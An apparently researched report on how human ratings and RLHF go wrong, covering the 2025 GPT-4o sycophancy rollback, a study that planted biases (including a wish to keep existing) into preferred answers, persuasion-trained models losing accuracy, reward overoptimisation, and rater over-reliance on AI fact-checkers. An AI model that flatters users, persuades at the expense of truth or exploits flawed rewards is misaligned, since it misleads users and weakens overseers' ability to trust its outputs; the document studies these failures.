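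### The ChatGPT update that users liked

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and began withdrawing it within days because it made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes that each looked beneficial but may together have made GPT‑4o more sycophantic. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had similarly blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

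Users' approval also made the problem harder to notice. Before the release, OpenAI had tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. The results of its automated tests looked good too, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive response from users, and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI had used user feedback both to train the model and to test it, so testing could miss a bias that the feedback had introduced in training.

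This is the clearest case of human feedback making a widely used product worse. The account comes from OpenAI, which called it an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the effects of the changes. But the company had little reason to exaggerate its own mistake, and other research is consistent with its account. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites work in which users rated sycophantic replies as higher in quality and were more willing to return to the AI that gave them.

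The case is weaker evidence about paid raters than about users. ChatGPT users rate replies to their own questions, often about their own lives, while a paid rater usually judges a reply to a stranger and so has less reason to enjoy the flattery. The expert testers' doubts suggest that people with more experience can notice what users miss, although the testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style and did not explicitly identify sycophancy.

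### Unwanted content in the better answer

Raters can reward something they don't like, or haven't noticed, if it appears in the better of two answers. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) demonstrated this in *Alignment Tampering* with a deliberately harmless example. They trained a model to respond to requests containing the words "can you" with either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor answer that didn't, each about half the time.

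GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, in place of human raters. In 41.2% of the resulting pairs, only the higher-ranked answer mentioned AI, while in 0.1% only the lower-ranked one did. When two answers differed mainly in whether they mentioned AI, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the mention 79.4% of the time, so the imbalance did not come from a preference for the mention itself. In a survey that followed the same procedure with people, the bias was nearly the same, with only the higher-ranked answer mentioning AI in 36.1% of pairs and only the lower-ranked one in 1.3%.

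After a model was trained on GPT-4.1's rankings, the share of its answers that mentioned AI rose from 19.4% to nearly 100%. The researchers also built models whose better answers contained sexist claims, promoted brands such as Coca-Cola or expressed a wish to keep existing. Choosing the highest-reward answer from several that each model wrote made all nine tested biases more common.

Even a weak link between quality and bias was enough to increase the bias. When the biased answers were only slightly better, choosing the best of 16 raised the share that mentioned AI from 11.0% to 33.2%. When the two kinds of answer were about equally good, the share did not rise. The usual methods for making reward models more robust reduced the bias, but they also made the improvements in quality smaller.

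A false claim could spread in the same way if it appeared mainly in a model's best-written answers. Raters who judged writing quality perfectly but didn't check the claim would then reward the falsehood. Hahm and colleagues did not test this with factual errors, and they deliberately created the link between quality and bias. It is not known whether such links arise in ordinary training. They might if a model writes more fluently about popular myths than about obscure corrections, but nobody seems to have measured this.

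### Training a model to persuade

Researchers have also rewarded persuasion directly, rather than indirectly through ratings. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues used more than 56,000 conversations on 707 political issues to train a reward model that predicted how far each reply would change the other person's belief. In some versions, they also trained the persuading model on 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment.

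Training with a reward model that predicted changes in belief could make models substantially more persuasive. The reward model did not check facts, so a false claim could score as well as an equally convincing true one. In the same study, methods that increased persuasiveness tended to make the models' factual claims less accurate.

The participants were members of the public discussing politics, and the model was rewarded for changing their opinions. Paid raters usually know their job is to find mistakes, so they may be harder to persuade. The result is good evidence that training for persuasion can reduce accuracy, but only indirect evidence about ordinary RLHF, which also rewards correct answers when raters recognize them.

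*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI systems can also be more persuasive than human experts in written conversation. This may help raters reach the right verdict when the AI's argument is true. But when a rater reads only the model's argument for a wrong answer, that argument may be more persuasive than one from most human experts. This is one reason researchers have tried adding AI-written critiques and opposing arguments.

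## What do wrong ratings do to a reward model?

Raters' mistakes can make a model misleading through the reward model, which learns from thousands of ratings with no record of which ones are wrong. Random mistakes mostly weaken what the reward model learns, but mistakes that cluster on a topic can teach it to score false answers higher than true ones.

### Random mistakes shrink the reward

Suppose that an attentive rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability p, and that misclicks or haste reverse a share e of all labels at random. A label favours A if the rater preferred A and the label stayed intact, or if the rater preferred B and the label flipped:

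observed preference for A = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e

Subtracting one half from both sides makes the effect easier to see:

observed preference − 1/2 = (1 − 2e)(p − 1/2)

Flipping each label with probability e multiplies a preference's distance from an even split by 1 − 2e. Suppose the correct labels favour response A over response B. If e is below 0.5, A stays ahead, but by a smaller amount. At 0.5 the labels carry no information, and above 0.5 the factor is negative, so B comes out ahead.

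If a reward model fits the labels exactly, its margin for A (A's reward minus B's) is ln(observed preference / (1 − observed preference)), which is the Bradley-Terry formula solved for the difference in rewards. The table shows the result when an attentive rater prefers A 90% of the time.

| Labels reversed | Observed preference for A | Margin for A |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 |
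| 20% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 42% | −0.32 |

Cai and Li's model of inattentive users uses the same formula, with attentiveness in place of 1 − 2e. A user who reverses 20% of labels has an attentiveness of 0.6. Their attentiveness scale stops at 0, so it cannot represent raters who do worse than chance.

### A model that recognizes the topic can learn the falsehood

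In the invented set of 1,000 comparisons, raters chose the true answer on 80% of the 900 ordinary items and 35% of the 100 contaminated ones. Assume that an informed rater would always prefer the true answer. Then p is 1, and the flip rate is simply the share of mistakes, 20% on ordinary items and 65% on contaminated ones. The margins for the true answer are:

ordinary items: ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39

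contaminated items: ln(0.35 / 0.65) = −0.62

A reward model that cannot tell contaminated items from other items gives both the same margin. Raters chose the true answer 75.5% of the time overall, so the pooled margin is ln(0.755 / 0.245) = 1.13. The model therefore scores the true answer higher even on contaminated items, where most of its training labels were wrong, which means a reward model can be more accurate than its raters.

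A reward model's input includes the question, and questions contaminated by misleading content often share a topic, such as a health myth or an event that only unreliable sites cover. If the model can distinguish those topics from others, it can learn a separate margin between answer scores for them.

| Reward model | Margin, ordinary items | Margin, contaminated items | Matches the raters | Matches the gold labels |
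|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot recognize contaminated topics | 1.13 | 1.13 | 75.5% | 100% |
| Recognizes contaminated topics | 1.39 | −0.62 | 78.5% | 90% |

Training pushes the reward model towards the one in the second row, because that model predicts the labels better. A developer who compared the two models on fresh ratings from the same raters would also choose the second. More ratings of the same kind would only make the negative margin more certain, and taking the majority of five ratings would lower it to −1.18.

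The perfect score in the first row is idealized because it assumes that the reward model can identify the true answer whenever the labels favor it on average. A real reward model relies on what it learned from its training text, which may contain the same falsehood.

Researchers increasingly assume that label errors depend on the item being rated. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models the chance that a preference label is flipped as a function of the content and how the two answers relate. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that complex or ambiguous questions produce more disagreement, and that reward models trained on noisy labels tend to memorize the errors.

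### What happens when researchers reverse labels on purpose

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) tested how wrong labels affect the training of a small language model. One version of the model summarized Reddit posts and another held helpful conversations. A much larger reward model judged which of two answers was better, and the researchers treated its verdicts as correct. They corrupted between 5% and 50% of these verdicts, trained the small model on the resulting labels with direct preference optimization, and counted how often its answers beat those of the starting model.

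When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, adding 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than half the time with 45% of labels wrong, but at 50%, training made it worse than before. The small drop at low error rates makes sense because a win depends on which answer ranks higher, and random flips below 50% shrink the margin between answers but preserve their ranking.

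The researchers tested three kinds of labeling error: random flips, errors that were more likely when two answers were close in quality, and errors caused by adding random noise to the scores. At the same overall rate, all three did similar harm. But in each case, the better answer was still more likely to win whenever fewer than half the labels were wrong. The experiment included nothing like a contaminated item, on which most raters choose the worse answer. The result is good evidence that training tolerates a lot of random error, but it doesn't show that training tolerates systematic error.

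*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) measured the reward model directly, after replacing some of its training labels with random ones. Its accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of comparisons with known better answers, fell gradually from 84.3% with the original labels to 53.2%, close to chance, when every label was random. A random label is still right about half the time, so fully random labels amount to a flip rate of roughly 50%. *PaTaRM* (2025) also found that the accuracy of an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model fell steadily to chance as more labels were flipped.

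Wrong labels can do much of their damage to a reward model without lowering its accuracy much. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained two reward models on the HH-RLHF dataset after swapping up to half of its labels. Swapping 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, too little for most quality checks to detect. The average margin was far more sensitive, halving at about 16% of labels swapped in the smaller model (86 million parameters) and about 33% in the larger one (2 billion).

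The flip formula predicts that the margin will halve by the time 25% of the labels are swapped, at the latest, so the larger model held up better than predicted. Real networks don't reproduce the proportions in their data exactly, and they don't give random scores when the labels carry no information. With half the labels swapped, the reward model tended to score longer answers higher. The correlation between length and reward was 0.39, compared with 0.16 for the original labels.

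The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. Wu again swapped 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the largest margins or those with the smallest. Swapping the largest-margin pairs left the reward largely intact, while swapping the smallest-margin pairs nearly destroyed it. With the smallest-margin pairs swapped, the smaller model reversed 40% of its preferences, almost as many as when half of all labels were swapped at random (44%).

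Wu concludes that structured errors do far more damage than random ones at the same rate. The experiment supports this only for close pairs, since reversing the labels on the clearest pairs was just as structured and did little harm. However, raters are most likely to make mistakes on close pairs. The experiment is also only indirect evidence about factual errors, because the labels in HH-RLHF mostly record which answer people found more helpful or less harmful.

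### How many real labels are wrong?

Gao, Alon and Metzler cite earlier work in which 19% to 37% of crowdworkers' preferences were wrong by a reference standard. Wu had 50 people on Prolific redo comparisons from the HH-RLHF dataset, and they agreed with the existing labels only 56.1% of the time. If all of this disagreement came from random errors that were equally common in both sets of labels, about 33% of the labels in each set would be wrong. Some of the disagreement is surely a matter of taste, so the real error rate is probably lower.

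Wu's participants also rarely noticed when a label did not match their choice. After four comparisons each, the next page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen and asked them to justify it. They did not object in 91% of the 200 cases, and some praised the answer they had just rejected. One person picked a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then defended a reply that called Lucifer a planet as specific and accurate. A written justification is therefore weak evidence that the recorded label matches the rater's choice.

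Software bugs can cause the same mix-up on a large scale. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples. Someone found the bug only months after release, by inspecting the data by hand.

### Why training harder on a flawed reward can backfire

If w is the weight of the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point, the model that best balances reward against penalty follows this rule:

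new odds of the true answer = old odds × exp(margin / w)

With a smaller w, training optimizes more strongly for the reward. Suppose the model starts by giving the true answer to 70% of questions and a false one to the rest, and the reward model has learned the margins of 1.39 and −0.62. A tenth of the questions are contaminated, as in the set of comparisons.

| Penalty weight | True answers, ordinary questions | True answers, contaminated questions | True answers overall |
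|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 90.3% | 55.7% | 86.9% |
| 0.5 | 97.4% | 40.4% | 91.7% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 0.5% | 90.0% |

The average reward rises with each row, but overall accuracy peaks and then falls slightly. The drop is easy to overlook, yet the model has gone from answering most contaminated questions correctly to getting almost all of them wrong. Strong training acts mainly on which answer ranks higher, so the reward model's small margin in favor of wrong answers was enough to cause this change.

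Researchers call this over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated a large "gold" reward model's scores as the truth, had it label 100,000 comparisons, and trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised for the smaller models' scores, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. The gold score first rose and later fell, while the smaller models' own scores kept rising.

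For best-of-n sampling, a simple formula fitted the gold score:

gain in real quality = d(a − bd)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the original model's. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant a describes how quickly quality improves at first, and b describes how much the reward model's flaws reduce that improvement. Quality peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b. For reinforcement learning, a similar formula with the logarithm of d inside the brackets fitted better.

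More comparisons and larger reward models gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance. A penalty for moving away from the starting point had the same effect on real quality as stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

They also worked out what random noise in the scores would do. Suppose that an answer's score is its true quality plus independent noise, and that both follow a bell curve with the same spread. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better than average. Selecting more strictly on such a score widens the gap between score and true quality but never makes true quality fall. True quality did fall in the experiments, so this kind of noise cannot have been the only flaw.

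The gold model's labels in this study contained no mistakes. Over-optimisation arose because the smaller reward models imitated the gold model imperfectly, so wrong ratings would add to a problem that exists even with perfect ones. Both problems appear in Wu's experiment, where each reward model picked the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. The benefit of picking shrank as the share of swapped labels grew, and at 50% it was effectively zero. Yet every reward model's scores, even at 50%, rose with the number of answers it could choose from.

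The problem persists without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimization formula for reinforcement learning also fits direct preference optimization and related methods, with GPT-4 judging quality.

The amount of preference data limits how hard a developer can usefully train. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the smaller of the logarithm of the number of comparisons and the permitted KL divergence. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, which raises the possible gain by only about 41%. Moving the model further from its starting point than the data support brings no more real improvement and risks over-optimisation.

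The rule closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, including some with noisy labels. But the researchers generated that noise from the Bradley-Terry formula, which always makes the better answer more likely to win. So the rule gives no reason to expect that more ratings will help when most raters believe the falsehood.

### A loss that corrects for random flips

A developer that knows what share of labels is wrong can correct for the errors during training. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) derived a method for doing this in direct preference optimization in *Provably Robust DPO*, and it also works for reward models.

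Training lowers a loss, a number that is large when a model predicts the labels badly. For a comparison that A won, the usual loss is:

L(A over B) = −ln P(A preferred to B)

The corrected loss for the same label, with an assumed flip rate e below 0.5, is:

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × L(A over B) − e × L(B over A)] / (1 − 2e)

The second term subtracts the expected influence of flipped labels, and the division restores the original scale. If the rater really preferred A, the label is intact with probability 1 − e, and the corrected loss is as above. With probability e the label is flipped, and A and B are swapped in the formula. When the two cases are averaged by probability, the L(B over A) terms are −e(1 − e) and +e(1 − e), so they cancel. The L(A over B) terms add up to (1 − e)² − e², which equals 1 − 2e and cancels the denominator. The average is therefore L(A over B), the loss that a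 clean label would have produced.

For example, take a flip rate of 20% and a model that gives A an 80% chance of winning. The ordinary loss is 0.22 if A is labeled the winner and 1.61 if B is. The corrected losses are −0.24 and 2.07. If A really won, the label is right 80% of the time and flipped 20% of the time, so the corrected loss averages 0.22, the same as the ordinary loss with the correct label. Individual corrected losses are more extreme than ordinary ones, so the method needs more data to average them out. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' bounds imply that it needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons as clean labels would, which is 2.8 times as many at a 20% flip rate and 25 times as many at 40%.

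The researchers tested the correction by training a small model to write positive film reviews, with 40% of labels flipped at random. A sentiment classifier scored the results from 0 to 1. Ordinary direct preference optimization reached 0.88 and the corrected version 0.99, the same as with clean labels. When the researchers instead used the labels to train a separate reward model, the scores were 0.78 without the correction, 0.94 with it and 0.99 with clean labels.

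The film-review test suits the method well because the flips were random and the developers knew their rate. On a real dialogue dataset, where nobody knew the rate, assuming 10% worked best. The improvement was smaller but still clear. A corrected version of Llama 2 raised its win rate over the starting model by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for the ordinary version.

### One error rate does not fit every item

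The correction reverses the formula for random flips. Given an observed preference q and a flip rate e, it estimates the true preference as (q − e) / (1 − 2e). In the 1,000 comparisons, the correction helps on ordinary items but does harm on contaminated ones.

| Assumed flip rate | Corrected preference for the true answer, ordinary items | Corrected preference for the true answer, contaminated items | Margin, contaminated items |
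|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no correction) | 80% | 35% | −0.62 |
| 10% | 87.5% | 31.3% | −0.79 |
| 20% | 100% | 25% | −1.10 |

A flip rate of 20% is right for the ordinary items, but on contaminated items it nearly doubles the margin in favour of the falsehood, because the method treats the minority of raters who chose the true answer as having misclicked. Contaminated items would need a flip rate of 65%, which is above the method's limit of 50%. A developer who knew which items were contaminated could reverse their labels instead.

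No one can tell from the ratings alone which items those are. If 65% of raters choose an answer, it may be the one that a majority of informed people prefer, or a falsehood that misled most of the raters. Cai and Li describe a milder version of this ambiguity. Fully attentive users who prefer one model 60% of the time produce the same ratings as users with an attentiveness of 0.2 who would always prefer it if they paid attention. Only outside evidence, such as a gold label, can distinguish these explanations.

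*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) replaces the single flip rate with a separate reliability weight for each comparison. A weight of 1 keeps the label, 0.5 makes it uninformative and 0 reverses it. The algorithm first trains a model on all the labels. It then lowers the weights of labels that the model strongly contradicts, trains again and repeats. The trained model's win rate did not fall as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%.

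Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on what any such method can detect from one label per comparison. Even if a developer knew the true margin, and flipped and intact labels were equally common, the best possible test would misjudge a label with this probability:

error = 1 / (1 + exp(size of the margin))

The test is wrong 20% of the time at a margin of 1.39 and about 5% of the time at a margin of 3, so it is reliable only when one answer is clearly better.

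On contaminated items, the method's effect depends on what the model learned in the first round of training. If the model could not recognize the topics, it favours the true answers, so it contradicts the wrong labels and the method may correct them. If the model learned the falsehood, it contradicts the correct labels, and the method may weaken or reverse them. The proof that the method finds flipped labels assumes that the model already tends to favour the correct answers after the first round.

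### Raters who misreport on purpose

Some wrong ratings are deliberate, like those of the contractor who told Cox about picking the worst answer. A more strategic rater might report false preferences to push a model towards their own views. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyses this case mathematically. It calls a training method strategyproof if no rater can get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences.

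They prove that existing methods, including ones designed for raters with differing views, are not strategyproof. In the worst case, a single dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In their example, a rater who disagrees with everyone else gains extra influence over the outcome by exaggerating a preference about a feature nobody cares about.

However, full protection against manipulation can greatly reduce how much raters benefit from the model. With k raters, any strategyproof method will, in the worst case, give them at most 1/k of the average benefit they would get from the best model. The proof relies on a classic theorem that a voting rule nobody can manipulate must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options. With ten raters, the first kind of rule may satisfy only one of them.

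Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates each rater's reward function as a list of weights on features of the answers, and works out how uncertain each estimate is. For each feature it takes the median of the raters' weights, then chooses the model that does best under the least favourable medians that the data allow.

Taking the median of the raters' weights limits the effect of exaggeration. Suppose that four raters give a feature weights of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, while a fifth reports −100. The average is −19.2, which would reverse what the group wants, but the median is 1.0. As each rater supplies more comparisons, the possible gain from lying shrinks towards zero. If the number of raters also grows, the resulting model approaches the best one for the group.

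These guarantees require strong assumptions. Each rater's reward must be a weighted sum of known features that can be adjusted independently of one another, and choices must follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Each rater's comparisons must also cover the whole range of models that training could produce. Real language models meet these conditions loosely at best. The result about a single rater is also a worst case.

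The method also aims to satisfy the raters' average preferences rather than to be accurate, so it gives them a reason to report what they believe, whether or not it is true. If three of the five raters had honestly given the feature a negative weight because they trusted the same false page, the median would be negative too.

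## Which AI fact-checking aids make raters more accurate?

A developer can't tell from the ratings alone which items misled its raters, so it has good reason to help them judge correctly. An AI tool that looks up facts can help, depending on what it shows the rater. In several experiments, passages from relevant pages made people more accurate or saved them time. When the AI also argued for a verdict, people tended to accept that verdict even when it was wrong.

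Asking people only about the items the AI is unsure about can also help. Both approaches depend on the AI finding reliable pages, and none of the experiments tested what happens when it doesn't.

### A test on sentences from real chatbot answers

The most relevant evidence comes from *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study. The researchers split Gemini's answers to real users' prompts from late 2023 and early 2024 into sentences and kept 1,918. Three people trained in fact-checking judged whether each sentence was accurate, and their majority verdict became the gold label. The researchers excluded any sentence that one of the three thought contained nothing to check.

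The raters in the experiments came from Prolific and were selected for general competence but not for fact-checking skill. They could search the web, and some also saw the work of an AI checker, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on human-written demonstrations.

The checker splits a sentence into separate claims. If the sentence calls strawberries a good source of vitamin C, the checker tests whether strawberries contain the vitamin and whether the amount is a large part of what a person needs. It then searches the web, gets about five results per query, and copies out the most useful quotations. Here, one page gives an adult's daily requirement as 40 mg and another gives the content of 100 g of strawberries as 58.8 mg. The checker explains what the quotations imply for each claim, and rates the whole sentence accurate only if every claim is accurate. A separate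 program confirms that the quotations match the search results word for word, so the checker can't invent a quotation, although it can choose a misleading one.

To measure the checker's confidence, the researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded the runs with formatting errors, which left about 33 on average. The most common verdict became the AI's rating, and the share of runs with that verdict became its confidence. For example, if 20 of 33 runs gave the verdict "accurate", the AI rated the sentence as accurate with 61% confidence. Confidence could not fall below 50%, because the checker used only two verdicts on these sentences. The measure worked fairly well: the AI was right more often when its confidence was higher.

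### Sending the AI's uncertain items to people

The AI was more accurate than the raters, but a combination of the two did better still.

| Who rates | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| One person without an aid | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people without an aid | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI where it is confident, otherwise a majority of people without an aid | 89.3% |
| AI where it is confident, otherwise a majority of people who see its evidence | 91.3% |

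In the first wave of the study, 475 people rated the sentences without an aid, giving an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. The paper's appendix lists the accuracy of their majority vote as 84.7% instead of 80.6%, without explaining the difference, but the AI's accuracy was higher than both figures.

The last two rows use routing by confidence, which accepts the AI's rating where the AI is confident and sends the remaining items to people. Jain and colleagues set the confidence threshold at 62%, which sent 280 sentences (14.6% of the set) to the raters. The next table's figures for the other 1,638 sentences are derived from the published totals.

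| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI right | Majority of unaided people right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 62% | 1,638 | 92.4% | 82.2% |
| 62% or below | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |

People also found the AI's uncertain sentences harder, but their accuracy fell by only about 11 points, while the AI's fell by 32. The benefit of routing depends on how many items go to people and how much better they are than the AI on those items:

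gain over AI alone = share sent to people × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on those items)

The gain here is 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5), or 1.6 points, which raises accuracy from the AI's 87.7% to 89.3%. There would have been no gain if people had been only as accurate as the AI on the same sentences.

The researchers chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result, so, as they acknowledge, 89.3% is probably slightly too high. But a range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone, so the improvement doesn't depend on one exact value. A developer would still need to check, using gold labels, that its own AI's confidence is a good guide to accuracy.

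### Quotations helped more than verdicts

People did better than the AI on the 280 uncertain sentences, so the AI's work might not help them. Jain and colleagues tested whether it did with ten separate groups of about 72 people each. One group had no aid, and each of the others saw a different selection of the checker's output. The table gives the accuracy of individual raters, which is lower than the accuracy of a majority vote.

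| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The paper doesn't state the last figure in its text, but it can be calculated approximately from the other two in that row. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did very well when the AI was right and worse than chance when it was wrong. This is over-reliance, which means following an AI aid when it is wrong and so doing worse than without it. Search results with quotations helped when the AI was right and did not measurably hurt accuracy when it was wrong.

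Raters over-relied on the AI's full output whether or not it included a confidence score, and also on a verdict and score shown without any reasoning. A verdict alone or reasoning alone also made raters less accurate when the AI was wrong, but not by a statistically significant amount. All the raters with an aid had read warnings that it could mislead them.

Showing raters search results without selected quotations barely changed their accuracy, which was 68.7%. Raters who saw only these results spent the longest on each sentence, probably because they had the most to read. The checker therefore seems to help by picking out the few lines that bear on a claim. Showing raters two opposing AI arguments did not help either.

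Paying for accuracy didn't stop raters from over-relying on the AI. In a further test, the researchers offered a bonus equal to an hour's pay to raters who were at least 80% accurate. With the bonus, raters without an aid were more accurate on the sentences that the AI had misjudged (67.1%, up from 61.4%), but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts were still significantly less accurate on those sentences than unaided raters.

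An aid that argues for a verdict can look harmless or even useful on average, depending on how often the AI is right. If the AI is right on a share a of the items, then:

accuracy with the aid = a × (accuracy when the AI is right) + (1 − a) × (accuracy when the AI is wrong)

The next table applies this to the study's figures. Only the middle row describes sentences that the raters judged. The other rows assume that raters would respond to right and wrong verdicts on easier or harder items as they did in the study.

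| AI's verdict is right on | No aid | Quotations | Quotations, reasoning and verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of items | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| 60.5% of items | 67% | 73% | 70% |
| 35% of items | 65% | 69% | 59% |

When the AI is usually right, showing raters its full output gives the highest average accuracy, so a developer who tested the aid on ordinary items would choose it. On items where the AI is mostly wrong, raters do worse with the full output than with no aid. Developers who route items to raters based on the AI's confidence deliberately give them a larger share of its mistakes, so an aid that works well on a whole dataset can be the wrong one for the items that people still rate.

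The evidence for quotations is weaker than the first results suggest. The difference between 67.3% and 73.3% had a p-value of 0.023, so a gap at least this large would appear in about one comparison in 43 if quotations had no effect. But the researchers compared nine aids with the unaided group and did not correct the p-value for the number of comparisons. If no aid had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one result this strong would be about 19%. In the test with a bonus, quotations raised accuracy by 3.5 points, which was not statistically significant.

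The finding of "no measurable harm" also does not rule out a loss of several points, because each group gave only very roughly 470 ratings on sentences that the AI had misjudged.

### Practised raters no longer needed the aid

The best result, 91.3%, came from a later experiment in which 264 people used the quotations. Individually, they were right on 75.1% of the 280 sentences, and their majority vote was right on 84.5%. Jain and colleagues compared the 91.3% with the 89.3% reached by routing to the unaided raters from the first wave. However, the later experiment was open to everyone who had taken part before, so many of its raters may have had more practice as well as an aid.

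A final wave of experiments can separate the two. The researchers recruited again from the same pool, which was by then more experienced, and ran separate experiments on the whole set with no aid, with quotations, and with fuller output. Unaided raters were now 82.7% accurate on the whole set, up from 75.1%. On the 280 uncertain sentences they were 74.1% accurate, almost as accurate as the earlier group with quotations.

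| Wave and aid | Accuracy with routing |
|---|---|
| First wave, no aid | 89.3% |
| Later experiment, quotations | 91.3% |
| Final wave, no aid | 90.3% |
| Final wave, quotations | 90.5% |
| Final wave, quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

Among practised raters, quotations added 0.2 points, which is no real difference. Practice therefore probably accounts for much of the improvement from 89.3% to 91.3%. The final wave had only 3.6 ratings per sentence, which makes its majority votes less reliable, so its figures are best compared with each other and not with earlier ones.

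The fullest aid reduced individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%, a statistically significant drop. This is consistent with the aid pulling raters towards the AI's verdicts, which were right on only 60.5% of these sentences. Such a pull would reduce accuracy more for raters who are more accurate without help.

It isn't clear why the raters improved. Jain and colleagues attribute it to experience with this task and with similar ones for other teams. Less able raters may also have dropped out, which the published comparison can't rule out because it doesn't follow the same people over time. Whatever the cause, an aid that a developer tested on newcomers may be useless or harmful a few months later, so the developer needs to keep comparing aided raters with unaided ones.

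### Other experiments also find over-reliance on explanations

An earlier experiment found much the same pattern with a far weaker AI. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave 80 crowdworkers 20 claims each, half of them false. The claims came from a game in which people use Wikipedia to write statements meant to fool other players. Some participants saw ten paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia by a search system. Others saw a short explanation in which GPT-3.5 judged the claim true or false based on those paragraphs.

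| What participants saw | All claims | Explanation right | Explanation wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | not reported |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| AI explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Paragraphs and explanation | not reported | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

The columns for right and wrong explanations split the claims the same way for every group, including participants who never saw an explanation. Participants were about equally accurate overall with paragraphs and with explanations, and explanations took less than half the time. But participants who saw a wrong explanation were much less accurate than those who saw only the claim.

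Adding the paragraphs to the explanation did not reliably prevent over-reliance. Accuracy on the claims with wrong explanations was 43%, which was not significantly better than with the explanation alone and was below the 54% for paragraphs alone. This supports leaving out the AI's argument rather than adding sources to it. With 16 people in each group, the experiment could detect only large effects, but over-reliance was large enough to detect.

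In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 people checked details that an AI had supposedly extracted from three science news articles, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. Participants could consult the full article, three passages from it, or an AI explanation. These aids looked almost equally good overall, but they differed more when the researchers examined wrong answers separately.

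The published averages are enough to work out the false positive rate, because the share of wrong answers is known:

false positive rate = (share of answers accepted − accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6

The last two columns of the table use this formula and its counterpart for correct answers. They are approximate.

| What participants saw | Seconds per correct judgement | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
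|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 26% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 19% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 60% | 2% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but people who saw the AI explanation accepted about three times as many wrong answers as those who saw passages. However, people who saw passages rejected correct answers more often, perhaps because three paragraphs did not always contain the necessary detail.

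If only 10% of the answers had been wrong and people had made errors at the same rates, they would have been about 92% accurate with the AI explanation and 84% accurate with passages. The explanation would have looked clearly better, even though people using it missed most of the wrong answers.

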